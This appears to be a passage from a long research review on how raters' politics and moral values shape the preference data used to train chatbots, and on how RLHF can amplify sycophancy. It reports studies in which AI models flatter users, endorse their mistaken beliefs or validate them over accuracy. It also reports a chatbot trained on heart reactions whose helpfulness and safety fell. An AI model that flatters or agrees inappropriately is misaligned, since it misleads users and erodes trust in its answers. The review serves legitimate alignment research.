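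| Quality | Odds of a higher rating, conservatives relative to liberals | Conservative's chance of agreeing, if a similar liberal's is 50% | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 | 56% | 0.006 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% | 0.010 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 51% | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 48% | 0.50 |

In describing the first two results, Ali and colleagues say that conservatives found the answers 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware. These percentages are differences in odds, not in scores. A 27% increase in odds would raise a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware to about 56%. The differences between Black and white raters were larger than these political differences on both qualities, with odds ratios of 1.58 and 1.44.

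Politics had no significant effect on the other three ratings. The helpfulness result is the most relevant to preference-based training, because developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful. But conservatives and liberals could have the same average helpfulness rating even if conservatives found the Republican-style answers more helpful and liberals found the equality-focused ones more helpful.

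Ali and colleagues had the data to test whether conservatives were especially generous to the Republican-style answers, but they report no such test. Their published regression accounts for the instruction behind each answer, but treats its effect on ratings as the same for every rater. Even if conservatives were especially generous to those answers, it would be unclear whether they liked the wording or the opinions, since telling a model to answer as a Republican voter probably changes both.

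People with the same politics also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the whole sample, people gave differing ratings to about 85% of answers on a given quality. Someone who hires one liberal and one conservative to represent their two sides might therefore get quite different judgements from another such pair.

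### What models learned from these ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings. They trained one version of each model on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on conservatives', with equal numbers of ratings from both groups. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to check whether the models' answers showed emotional awareness. Answers from the liberal-trained versions did so about 5 percentage points more often (p = 0.010), and the two versions did not differ significantly in toxicity.

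So a fairly small difference between groups of raters can show up in a model's behaviour. Other experiments have tested training on partisan feedback more directly. In this one, conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet, curiously, the models trained on their ratings showed less of it.

This could be because conservative raters applied a lower standard. If they called most answers emotionally aware, their ratings would distinguish less between good and bad answers. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's scores match the liberal raters' idea of emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with those scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but that does not rule out this explanation. Neither explanation requires raters to have favoured their own moral vocabulary.

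The researchers also tested what to do when raters disagree, this time using all the toxicity ratings together.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is informative. Part of the benefit could come from having more training data, since unanimous ratings were rare, but averaging the ratings, which leaves one label per answer, did nearly as well.

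Majority voting was also a weak baseline. Each answer had about three raters choosing from five options, so ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random. That may be why majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating. The experiment supports keeping raters' disagreement in the data, but it doesn't show whether the useful disagreement was political or moral.

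### People who want AI to share their values

The raters in that study judged answers to other people's prompts, but participants in PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, rated answers to their own. The dataset covers 1,394 people from 74 countries, who filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to some of 21 language models. They could talk about anything they liked, about something they considered controversial, or about their values. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a 100-point slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

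This is author-coupled labelling. Because the dataset links each score to a survey, researchers can also reweight the raters to imitate a different pool.

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 of these conversations. The researchers used Perspective API to estimate how likely each answer was to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity, reasoning (making specific, well-argued points) and nuance (including several points of view). Scores for reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated that the researchers merged them into one measure.

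This combined measure predicted high scores better than anything else did. Its effect was also stronger in conversations about controversial subjects (a coefficient of 1.57) than in conversations about any subject (1.02). That is encouraging, because we would most expect people to reward agreement instead of argument when the subject is controversial.

The survey also asked how important it was that an AI model "reflects my values or cultural perspectives". People who answered above the midpoint rewarded reasoning and nuance less than others did. The difference was 0.29, compared with an overall effect of 1.22, so they still preferred well-reasoned answers, but by roughly a quarter less. They also gave relatively higher scores to answers that showed curiosity, for example by asking a follow-up question.

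These raters may have disliked hearing other points of view, which would be a form of self-agreement. But the merged measure can't separate a dislike of opposing views from a lower regard for careful argument. The difference is also about as large as the one between white and non-white raters (0.31), so wanting an AI to share one's values isn't an unusually strong influence.

Another result is closer to the question of moral vocabulary. Perspective API's affinity measure detects references to shared interests, motivations or outlooks. People who wanted AI to reflect their values seemed to score answers with such references higher, by 0.24. The evidence favoured this effect over its opposite by 22 to 1, short of the researchers' threshold of 100 to 1. This tentative result is worth following up, though an answer can claim a shared outlook without using anyone's moral vocabulary.

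The analysis also found one clear case of people favouring their own style. Toxic answers generally got lower scores, but people who had written toxic prompts marked them down less. The score depended on a match between the person and the answer, as it would if raters favoured answers that echoed their own morals. But toxicity isn't a moral foundation, and the researchers did not compare left-wing and right-wing raters.

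### Ratings that change from one day to the next

All of this assumes that scores reflect what raters really think, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many do not. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same prompt and answer more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and another 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot. Most of the inconsistent ratings of answers on value-laden subjects fell into the second group.

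PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, has similar problems. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, and a reworded version of it 0. When two prompts meant the same thing, about 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found, using PluriHarms, that removing the most inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm labels. The raters who remained were stricter. On average, the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Part of that gap may come from how consistency is measured, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce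 a better reward model.

Most of the political differences would probably remain if raters were consistent. Inconsistent raters could create a false political gap if one side had more of them, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that ideology and other personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Noise spread evenly across the political spectrum makes real differences look smaller rather than creating false ones. If half the variation in a set of ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.25 with ideology would show up as about 0.18. The effect of politics on people with settled opinions may therefore be larger than these studies suggest.

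For the same reason, noise makes null results harder to interpret. Judging from the coefficient and p-value that Ali and colleagues report for helpfulness, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2.

The objection is stronger against the idea that differences between liberals' and conservatives' scores reflect settled values. If people who form opinions on the spot go by surface wording, the two groups could differ reliably even if few of their members had a firm view of the answer they were rating.

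Testing people twice also can't show whether they understand the question in the same way as each other. Suppose a man complains bitterly about women and a chatbot sympathises with him. One rater might call the answer emotionally aware because it responds to his feelings, while another might call it insensitive because of what it implies about women. Each could repeat their score a month later. Ali and colleagues gave everyone a definition of emotional awareness, but it refers only to considering the user's emotions, which allows both readings.

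### From different scores to different choices

Even a stable gap between liberals' and conservatives' scores may have no effect on a reward model trained on choices. Some raters give high marks to everything, but this raises the scores of both answers equally, so it can't change which one they pick. Leniency can still affect the training data if developers build pairs from different people's scores, because a generous rater may score a poor answer higher than a strict rater scores a good one.

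Take the two answers about the ageing father, and imagine that liberals and conservatives score them out of 5 in either of these ways.

| | Answer about family and respect | Answer about loneliness and the sister | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: conservatives | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Case A: liberals | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Case B: conservatives | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Case B: liberals | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

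In both cases conservatives' average is 0.2 points higher. In case A they are merely more generous, and neither group prefers either answer. In case B each group prefers the answer in its own moral terms. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to work out how much each group prefers the first answer to the second, and then compare the groups:

$$D = \big[\bar s_C(y_1) - \bar s_C(y_2)\big] - \big[\bar s_L(y_1) - \bar s_L(y_2)\big].$$

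$C$ stands for conservatives, $L$ for liberals, and $\bar s$ for a group's average score. $D$ is 0 in case A and 0.8 in case B.

The political gaps that Ali and colleagues report are differences in averages, so they fit either case. Sap and colleagues' results do imply a nonzero $D$, since conservatives were less offended than liberals by racist posts and more offended by swearing. But those posts differed in content, unlike the answers about the father. A rater who objects more to racism than to swearing is judging content, which doesn't show a preference for moral vocabulary.

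Researchers could narrow the gap with existing data. D3CODE contains its raters' moral foundations scores and several hundred comments tagged for moral sentiment, so they could check whether people who prize loyalty or purity rate comments that invoke that value as less offensive. They would still be measuring offence at social media comments, where a rater may forgive a harsh remark because they agree with it.

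## Do people prefer AI answers that share their views?

People usually rate an AI answer higher when it takes their side, and when choosing a chatbot, they tend to pick one that seems close to their own politics. The experiments behind these findings changed the verdict, the amount of flattery, or the brand or news outlets attached to the AI. None changed only the answer's moral vocabulary.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided some of the early evidence. It examined which AI answers people had preferred and found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs helped predict the choice. Researchers still cite it to explain why chatbots are so agreeable; *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is one example. But an agreeable answer may also be better in ways this kind of analysis misses. Later researchers had more control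 because they set the AI to agree or disagree.

### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI reply that either approved of the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to approve or disapprove. The approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

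| Experiment | Effect of approval on rated quality (1-to-7 scale) | Effect on likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Judging from the confidence interval, approving answers in the live chats were rated about a third of a standard deviation higher in quality. If two answers' ratings were independent, the approving one would be rated higher in roughly 59% of comparisons. These answers gave opposite verdicts on someone's own behaviour, so changing only the moral vocabulary would probably have a smaller effect. However, people might show a stronger preference when choosing directly between two replies, because differences in how generously they rate would no longer obscure it.

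People preferred the approving replies even though the advice did not serve them better, at least by the forum's standards. Participants who got approval felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

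The experiments with imagined disputes resemble a paid rater's work in that participants had no behaviour of their own to defend. They still rated approving answers higher when they took the user's point of view. Answers that side with the user may therefore score well even when raters did not write the prompts themselves, if they try to imagine what the user would like.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of some replies, making them either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, but this had no significant overall effect on rated quality. Tone is different from moral vocabulary, but the result suggests that people can be fairly indifferent to wording when the verdict matters to them. Labeling the replies as human or AI had a bigger effect, with people rating the same replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a human had written them.

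The approving replies differed from the disapproving ones in reasoning as well as verdict, since they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from people rewarding approval and how much from punishing criticism.

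None of the personal traits the researchers tested, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed how much people preferred approval. A preference this widespread could make a model sycophantic even if raters didn't favor answers that echoed their own moral foundations.

### Agreement that passes for neutrality

People also like chatbots to agree with them on political questions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Participants consistently preferred, and chose to talk to, chatbots that validated their beliefs over chatbots that challenged them.

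The agreeing chatbots validated people and gave them a one-sided set of facts. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the validation drove their enjoyment. If raters favor answers they enjoy, they could reward an answer for making them feel understood, whatever evidence it contains. Hearing advice in your own moral terms might well feel like validation, even when the advice is unwelcome, but these experiments did not test that combination.

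Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also often described an AI that merely echoed their views as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Asking raters to be impartial may therefore not solve the problem, because a rater who sincerely looks for the impartial answer may pick the one they agree with.

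A much larger study found that many people can spot a slant towards their own side. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political issues. Participants compared the answers head to head and made 180,126 assessments of their political slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

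The difference from Rathje and colleagues' result may come from the task. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people to look for slant and gave them a second answer to compare, whereas people talking to a chatbot that agrees with them have little reason to look for it. A Democrat who does notice that an answer leans left can still think it is the better answer.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers were more ambivalent, people saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall later wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want sycophantic AI that keeps them in echo chambers.

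The increase among Republicans is weak evidence for that view. A neutral answer was presumably closer to their opinions than the usual left-leaning one, so they would have liked it more whether they wanted neutrality or agreement. Democrats are the better test, because they should like neutral answers less if they want agreement. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, also from the Free Systems newsletter, mentions research suggesting that users prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these leave them less informed.

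### How much agreement people want

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a simple echo effect. In the experiment, 1,500 people received advice from an AI on decision tasks from 30 settings, some moral and some not. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Even so, the advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, which the vast majority of experts surveyed had not predicted.

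Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect, so sycophancy did influence people's decisions. But participants did not prefer the more sycophantic AI or seek out its advice on the tasks where it was more likely to push them further in the direction they already leaned.

This result may not contradict the earlier experiments, because they offered people a different choice. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and Rathje and colleagues compared agreement with challenge. Schwardmann compared different amounts of sycophancy, starting from an AI about as sycophantic as other leading models. People may dislike being contradicted without wanting more and more agreement. The readers in *Green and Good?* likewise penalised a moral mismatch more clearly than they rewarded a match.

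The settings also differ. Someone making a decision can benefit from information they hadn't considered, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mostly want support. A rater comparing answers about the ageing father could judge them by how informative or how supportive they are. The instructions might affect which standard the rater uses, so researchers should report exactly what they asked.

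### Choosing a chatbot before reading its answers

Companies could offer chatbots with different political outlooks. Hall told Stanford GSB that this might lower the stakes, because no company would dictate values to everyone, but also asked whether it is good for people to choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe. Two experiments suggest that people would sort themselves by politics, but only roughly.

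In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans a choice of two chatbots for checking news headlines. Both ran on the same OpenAI model, but one searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning outlook, while the other had right-leaning sites and instructions. The researchers did not tell people about these instructions, but they did give examples of the outlets each bot used, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left bot, and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot.

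The left bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. These differences are large, but people were choosing between lists of news outlets and had not yet seen an answer from either bot.

Politics mattered much less once people were using the bots. He and colleagues had another 412 people use both bots in turn. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in that headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. It rose slightly more if the bot matched the person's politics, but the researchers call this difference negligible. A mismatch mattered mainly when the headline was also far from the person's politics. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by 0.96 points. A person might therefore avoid a chatbot because of its sources and still believe what it tells them.

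In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who received a short message saying it was biased against their party than to those who received a neutral message.

The second experiment on choice, by Michael Heseltine and colleagues, tested whether politics still matters when people are paid for accuracy. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accurate answers. Some participants saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels.

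Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and by 19.9 points in the paid one. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If there had been only two systems, and each party had favored the politically closer one equally, these gaps would mean that people picked it about 55% and 60% of the time. Because the paid task came second, the wider gap may be due more to what people had already seen than to the money.

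People also tended to stick with a system. Across the experiment, 71% returned to one they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random from the four. The rate was about 77% among people who saw brand names and 65% among those who did not, calculated from figures given by Törnberg and colleagues. Brand names seem to have increased people's loyalty, but most of it remained without them.

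A brand's political reputation can differ from the slant of its answers. Hall reports that Americans considered Grok the most left-wing of the major models on contentious political questions, but in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) it was the only model whose default answers did not lean liberal, as measured by approval ratings from both political sides. Republicans who choose Grok may be going by its reputation, its answers, or something unrelated to politics.

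When raters don't see which company's model wrote each answer, the company's reputation should have little direct effect on a reward model trained on their choices. Reputation could still determine which users give feedback to which company.

### An experiment on moral vocabulary alone

All these studies changed something other than moral vocabulary, and often several things at once.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
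|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Verdict on the user's behaviour, tone, human or AI label | Rated quality, trust, wish to return |
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreement with the user's politics, including validation and one-sided facts | Preferred chatbot, enjoyment, attitudes |
| Schwardmann | Amount of sycophancy | Decisions, preferred AI |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Model, instruction to be neutral | Perceived slant, interest in using the model |
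| He and colleagues | News sources and political outlook | Choice of bot, trust in headlines |
| Heseltine and colleagues | AI system, brand name or neutral label | Choice of system |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Warning about political bias | Persuasion |

A direct test would first measure raters' moral foundations with the MFQ-2, ideally some days before the main task so that the questionnaire doesn't prime them to think in moral categories. The raters would then compare unlabelled pairs of answers like the two about the ageing father, similar in length and shown in random order.

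Call the answer based on care $A$ and the one based on loyalty $B$. Researchers could then fit

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{choose } A) = a + g\,(M_A - M_B) + d\,(Q_A - Q_B),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} P = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, and $M$ and $Q$ stand for moral match and quality of reasoning, as before. The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers' scores, without the verdict because both answers share it.

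The number $g$ measures how strongly choices follow the moral match. In the simplest version, $M$ is the rater's own score on the foundation that the answer uses. A rater who scores 4.5 on care and 2.5 on loyalty has a match difference of 2. If $g$ is 0.1, $a$ is zero and the answers are equally good, the logit is 0.2 and this rater picks the care answer 55% of the time. If a rater scores the same on both foundations, the match difference is zero and the equation predicts no preference, however large $g$ is. Butterfill makes this point about conservatives, and the experiment could check it for each rater.

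The number $d$ measures how strongly choices follow the quality of the reasoning. If $d$ were 0.4 per point on a quality scale, the match in this example would affect the choice as much as half a point of quality, and the rater would accept slightly worse reasoning if it came in familiar moral terms. A large $d$ and a small $g$ would be reassuring, because choices would then depend more on quality than on the match.

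Researchers can't estimate $d$ if both answers in every pair are equally well reasoned, because $Q_A - Q_B$ is then always zero. So some pairs need a deliberate flaw in one answer, such as ignoring the objection that a career matters too. Judges with varied moral profiles should first confirm that they notice the flaw, or the quality scores could have the same bias researchers are trying to measure. Researchers could then check whether raters forgive a flaw more readily when the answer uses their own moral terms.

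The number $a$ measures how much all raters favor $A$ regardless of their values. In the fact-checking choices, 88.8% of liberals and 35.8% of conservatives chose the left bot, which correspond to 2.07 and −0.58 on the logit scale. If political match affects both groups equally, all raters share a preference of 0.74 for the left bot, enough for a 68% choice rate, and match adds 1.33 for liberals and subtracts 1.33 for conservatives. Moderates chose the left bot 75% of the time, which supports a shared preference but is somewhat higher than the equation predicts.

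Something similar could happen with moral vocabulary, because Reinero and colleagues found that most people on both sides put care first. If nearly everyone prefers the care answer, researchers who test only people who put care first could mistake this shared preference for raters favoring answers that match their own foundations. To estimate $g$ properly, researchers need people with different foundations to judge the same pairs.

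Two more versions of the answers would make the results easier to interpret. A plain answer with little moral language would help show whether raters reward a match or penalise a mismatch. The researchers could also change a few phrases in the care answer so that it mentions loyalty but gives no loyalty-based reason. If raters who prize loyalty like this version better than the original care answer, they are responding to the vocabulary, but if they prefer only the full loyalty answer, they may be responding to its reasons.

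The experiment need not be very large. If raters choose their own framing 55% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no preference, about 780 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment needs more comparisons when each rater makes several, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The last two columns below assume ten comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between the same rater's choices, which multiplies the number needed by 1.45.

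| How often raters choose their own framing | Independent comparisons needed | Comparisons needed at ten per rater | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 | about 280 | about 28 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,140 | about 114 |
| 52.5% | about 3,140 | about 4,550 | about 455 |

The bottom row is a realistic possibility, since the overall rate would be 52.5% if half the raters chose their own framing 55% of the time and the rest were indifferent. Even then, the experiment would need fewer people than any of the studies in the previous table. Writing enough pairs of answers would be harder. With only one or two dilemmas, the effect of an unlucky phrase in a single answer could be mistaken for an effect of moral foundations.

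## How would raters' preferences turn into a model that mirrors?

Training on raters' choices can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. If raters pick the answer written in their own moral terms 65% of the time, a trained model could end up writing that kind of answer 96% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for a related problem, a model that endorses a user's false belief. Its main theorem covers any behaviour that researchers can score, so it also applies to moral vocabulary, although the paper does not study that case.

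### From scores to a changed model

Shapira and colleagues begin with a finished reward model. The developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores from it, with a penalty for moving far from the base policy, meaning the chatbot's probabilities for its possible answers before this stage. If training finds the best trade-off, the new probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

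Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one answer scores 0.62 more than another and $\beta$ is 5. Its weight is then $e^{3.1}$, or about 22, times the other's, so if the two were equally likely before training, they end up at 96% and 4%.

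The covariance theorem applies this to a type of answer instead of a single one. Let $h$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. Then the change in how often the model shows the behaviour is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[h] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(h,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

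In the last expression, $p$ is how often the base policy shows the behaviour, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a larger average weight than answers that don't. If the base policy never or always shows the behaviour, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the behaviour's frequency can't change.

If $\beta$ is small, whether training makes a behaviour more or less common depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of answers with the behaviour minus the average score of answers without it. If $\beta$ is large, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues give an example of this kind. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher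 average, 1 against 0.5. Starting from an even split, a $\beta$ of 0.2 raises agreement slightly, to 51%, but a $\beta$ of 1 cuts it to 15% because the model learns to write the correction that scores 5. Similarly, training with a large $\beta$ could favour a few excellent answers based on loyalty even if raters usually preferred answers based on care.

### From choices to scores

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices, but only some choices affect it. When raters compare two answers that both agree with the user, their choice is not evidence of whether they like agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, in which only one answer shows the behaviour. They calculate the log-odds that raters pick that answer in each pair, and call the average the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule and the reward model fits them perfectly,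 this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak training would make the model agree slightly less.

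The equality can also fail when a pool mixes raters with opposed tastes. Even if liberals and conservatives each follow a Bradley–Terry rule, their combined choices among three or more answers usually don't, so a single reward model can't fit them exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is still positive if the statistic is large enough compared with the model's average error. For instance, if all choice probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.125 guarantees a positive gap.

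The statistic is defined for each prompt separately, so it can describe mirroring as well as a general preference for one moral view. Raters could favour agreement both with a user who defends filial duty and with one who rejects it. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn to favour whatever the user seems to believe, even if the dataset had equal numbers of prompts on each side.

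### Tests on factual questions

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored the answers with three open reward models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They favoured the correction on most prompts, so raters' influence did not consistently push towards flattery.

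The researchers then used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts.

This result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. It does show that the gap found in answers written under instructions to agree or correct also appears in answers that another model writes without them. But the test can't show that biased raters caused the gap. The instructions may also have changed the answers' style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself.

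Some evidence from real training suggests that a biased score has more effect as training goes on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used AI judges instead of human raters. They trained one version of a small Llama model with judging instructions that emphasised a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, and another with instructions that played it down. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that call for correction or qualification. Averaged over 20 values, the difference was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000.

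The researchers chose those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Even so, a 3-point difference is far smaller than the rise from 50% to 96% in the simple calculation. Real training may stop well short of the theoretical optimum, and the judges' scores also depended on many things besides agreement.

### Why raters might favour agreement

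Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour answers that agree with the user. A rater may want to support the person who wrote the prompt, even without sharing that person's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and favour the answer because it matches their own view.

If raters strongly favour answers that agree with their own views, the bias should be strongest under author-coupled labelling, where people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this method produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than using independent raters. They did not test the conjecture, and it could be wrong if raters mainly want to support the user, since independent raters can do that too.

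Three existing datasets of human choices offer some indirect evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how strongly the answers in them endorsed users' claims. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people who had put their own questions to two models. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose as if the requests were their own. For Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries chose among four answers to each prompt. Some prompts were preset and others were their own.

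Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Gap overall | Gap on contested moral claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

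On moral claims, the preference for agreement is strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people clearly judged answers to their own prompts. The conjecture predicts this, but the datasets also differ in their raters, subjects, instructions and answers. In Community Alignment, 70% of comparisons were ties on agreeableness, which limits how strong the measured preference can be. Without the ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

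Agreement is also often the right response. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. The grading is uncertain because pairs of AI graders gave the same verdict (one answer was more agreeable, or the two tied) only 54% to 61% of the time. But all three graders found a positive overall gap in every dataset.

Raters can like both agreement and accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found a preference in the HH-RLHF data for truthful answers as well as for answers that match the user's beliefs.

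Raters may also want to feel supported rather than have their views confirmed. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the assumptions in the user's question. About two thirds of the requests came from PRISM, where people rated answers to their own prompts, so this kind of labelling does not always produce a preference for the user's framing.

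Some developers already train on feedback from users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people gave to Meta's chatbot. When they gave this reward model a substantial role in training, heart reactions rose by 28%, the chatbot's tone became more positive, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When they gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

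Those results are about tone, not moral agreement. But the reward model's input could include up to ten turns of conversation before each answer, and those turns might contain enough clues about a user's values for the model to learn mirroring.

A cleaner test of the conjecture would have people write prompts, then have both the writers and strangers rate the same answers. Some strangers should share the writer's view and some should not. If those who share it favour agreement more than the others do, that would be evidence of self-agreement. If even strangers who reject the view favour agreement, they are probably trying to support the writer.

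### An example of tilt and mirroring

Raters' preferences can produce either a global tilt or mirroring, depending on who rates which prompts. In a hypothetical case, the two answers about the ageing father, one based on care and the other on loyalty, are equally good. Raters on each side pick their own side's answer 65% of the time. Before training, the model gives each answer half the time.

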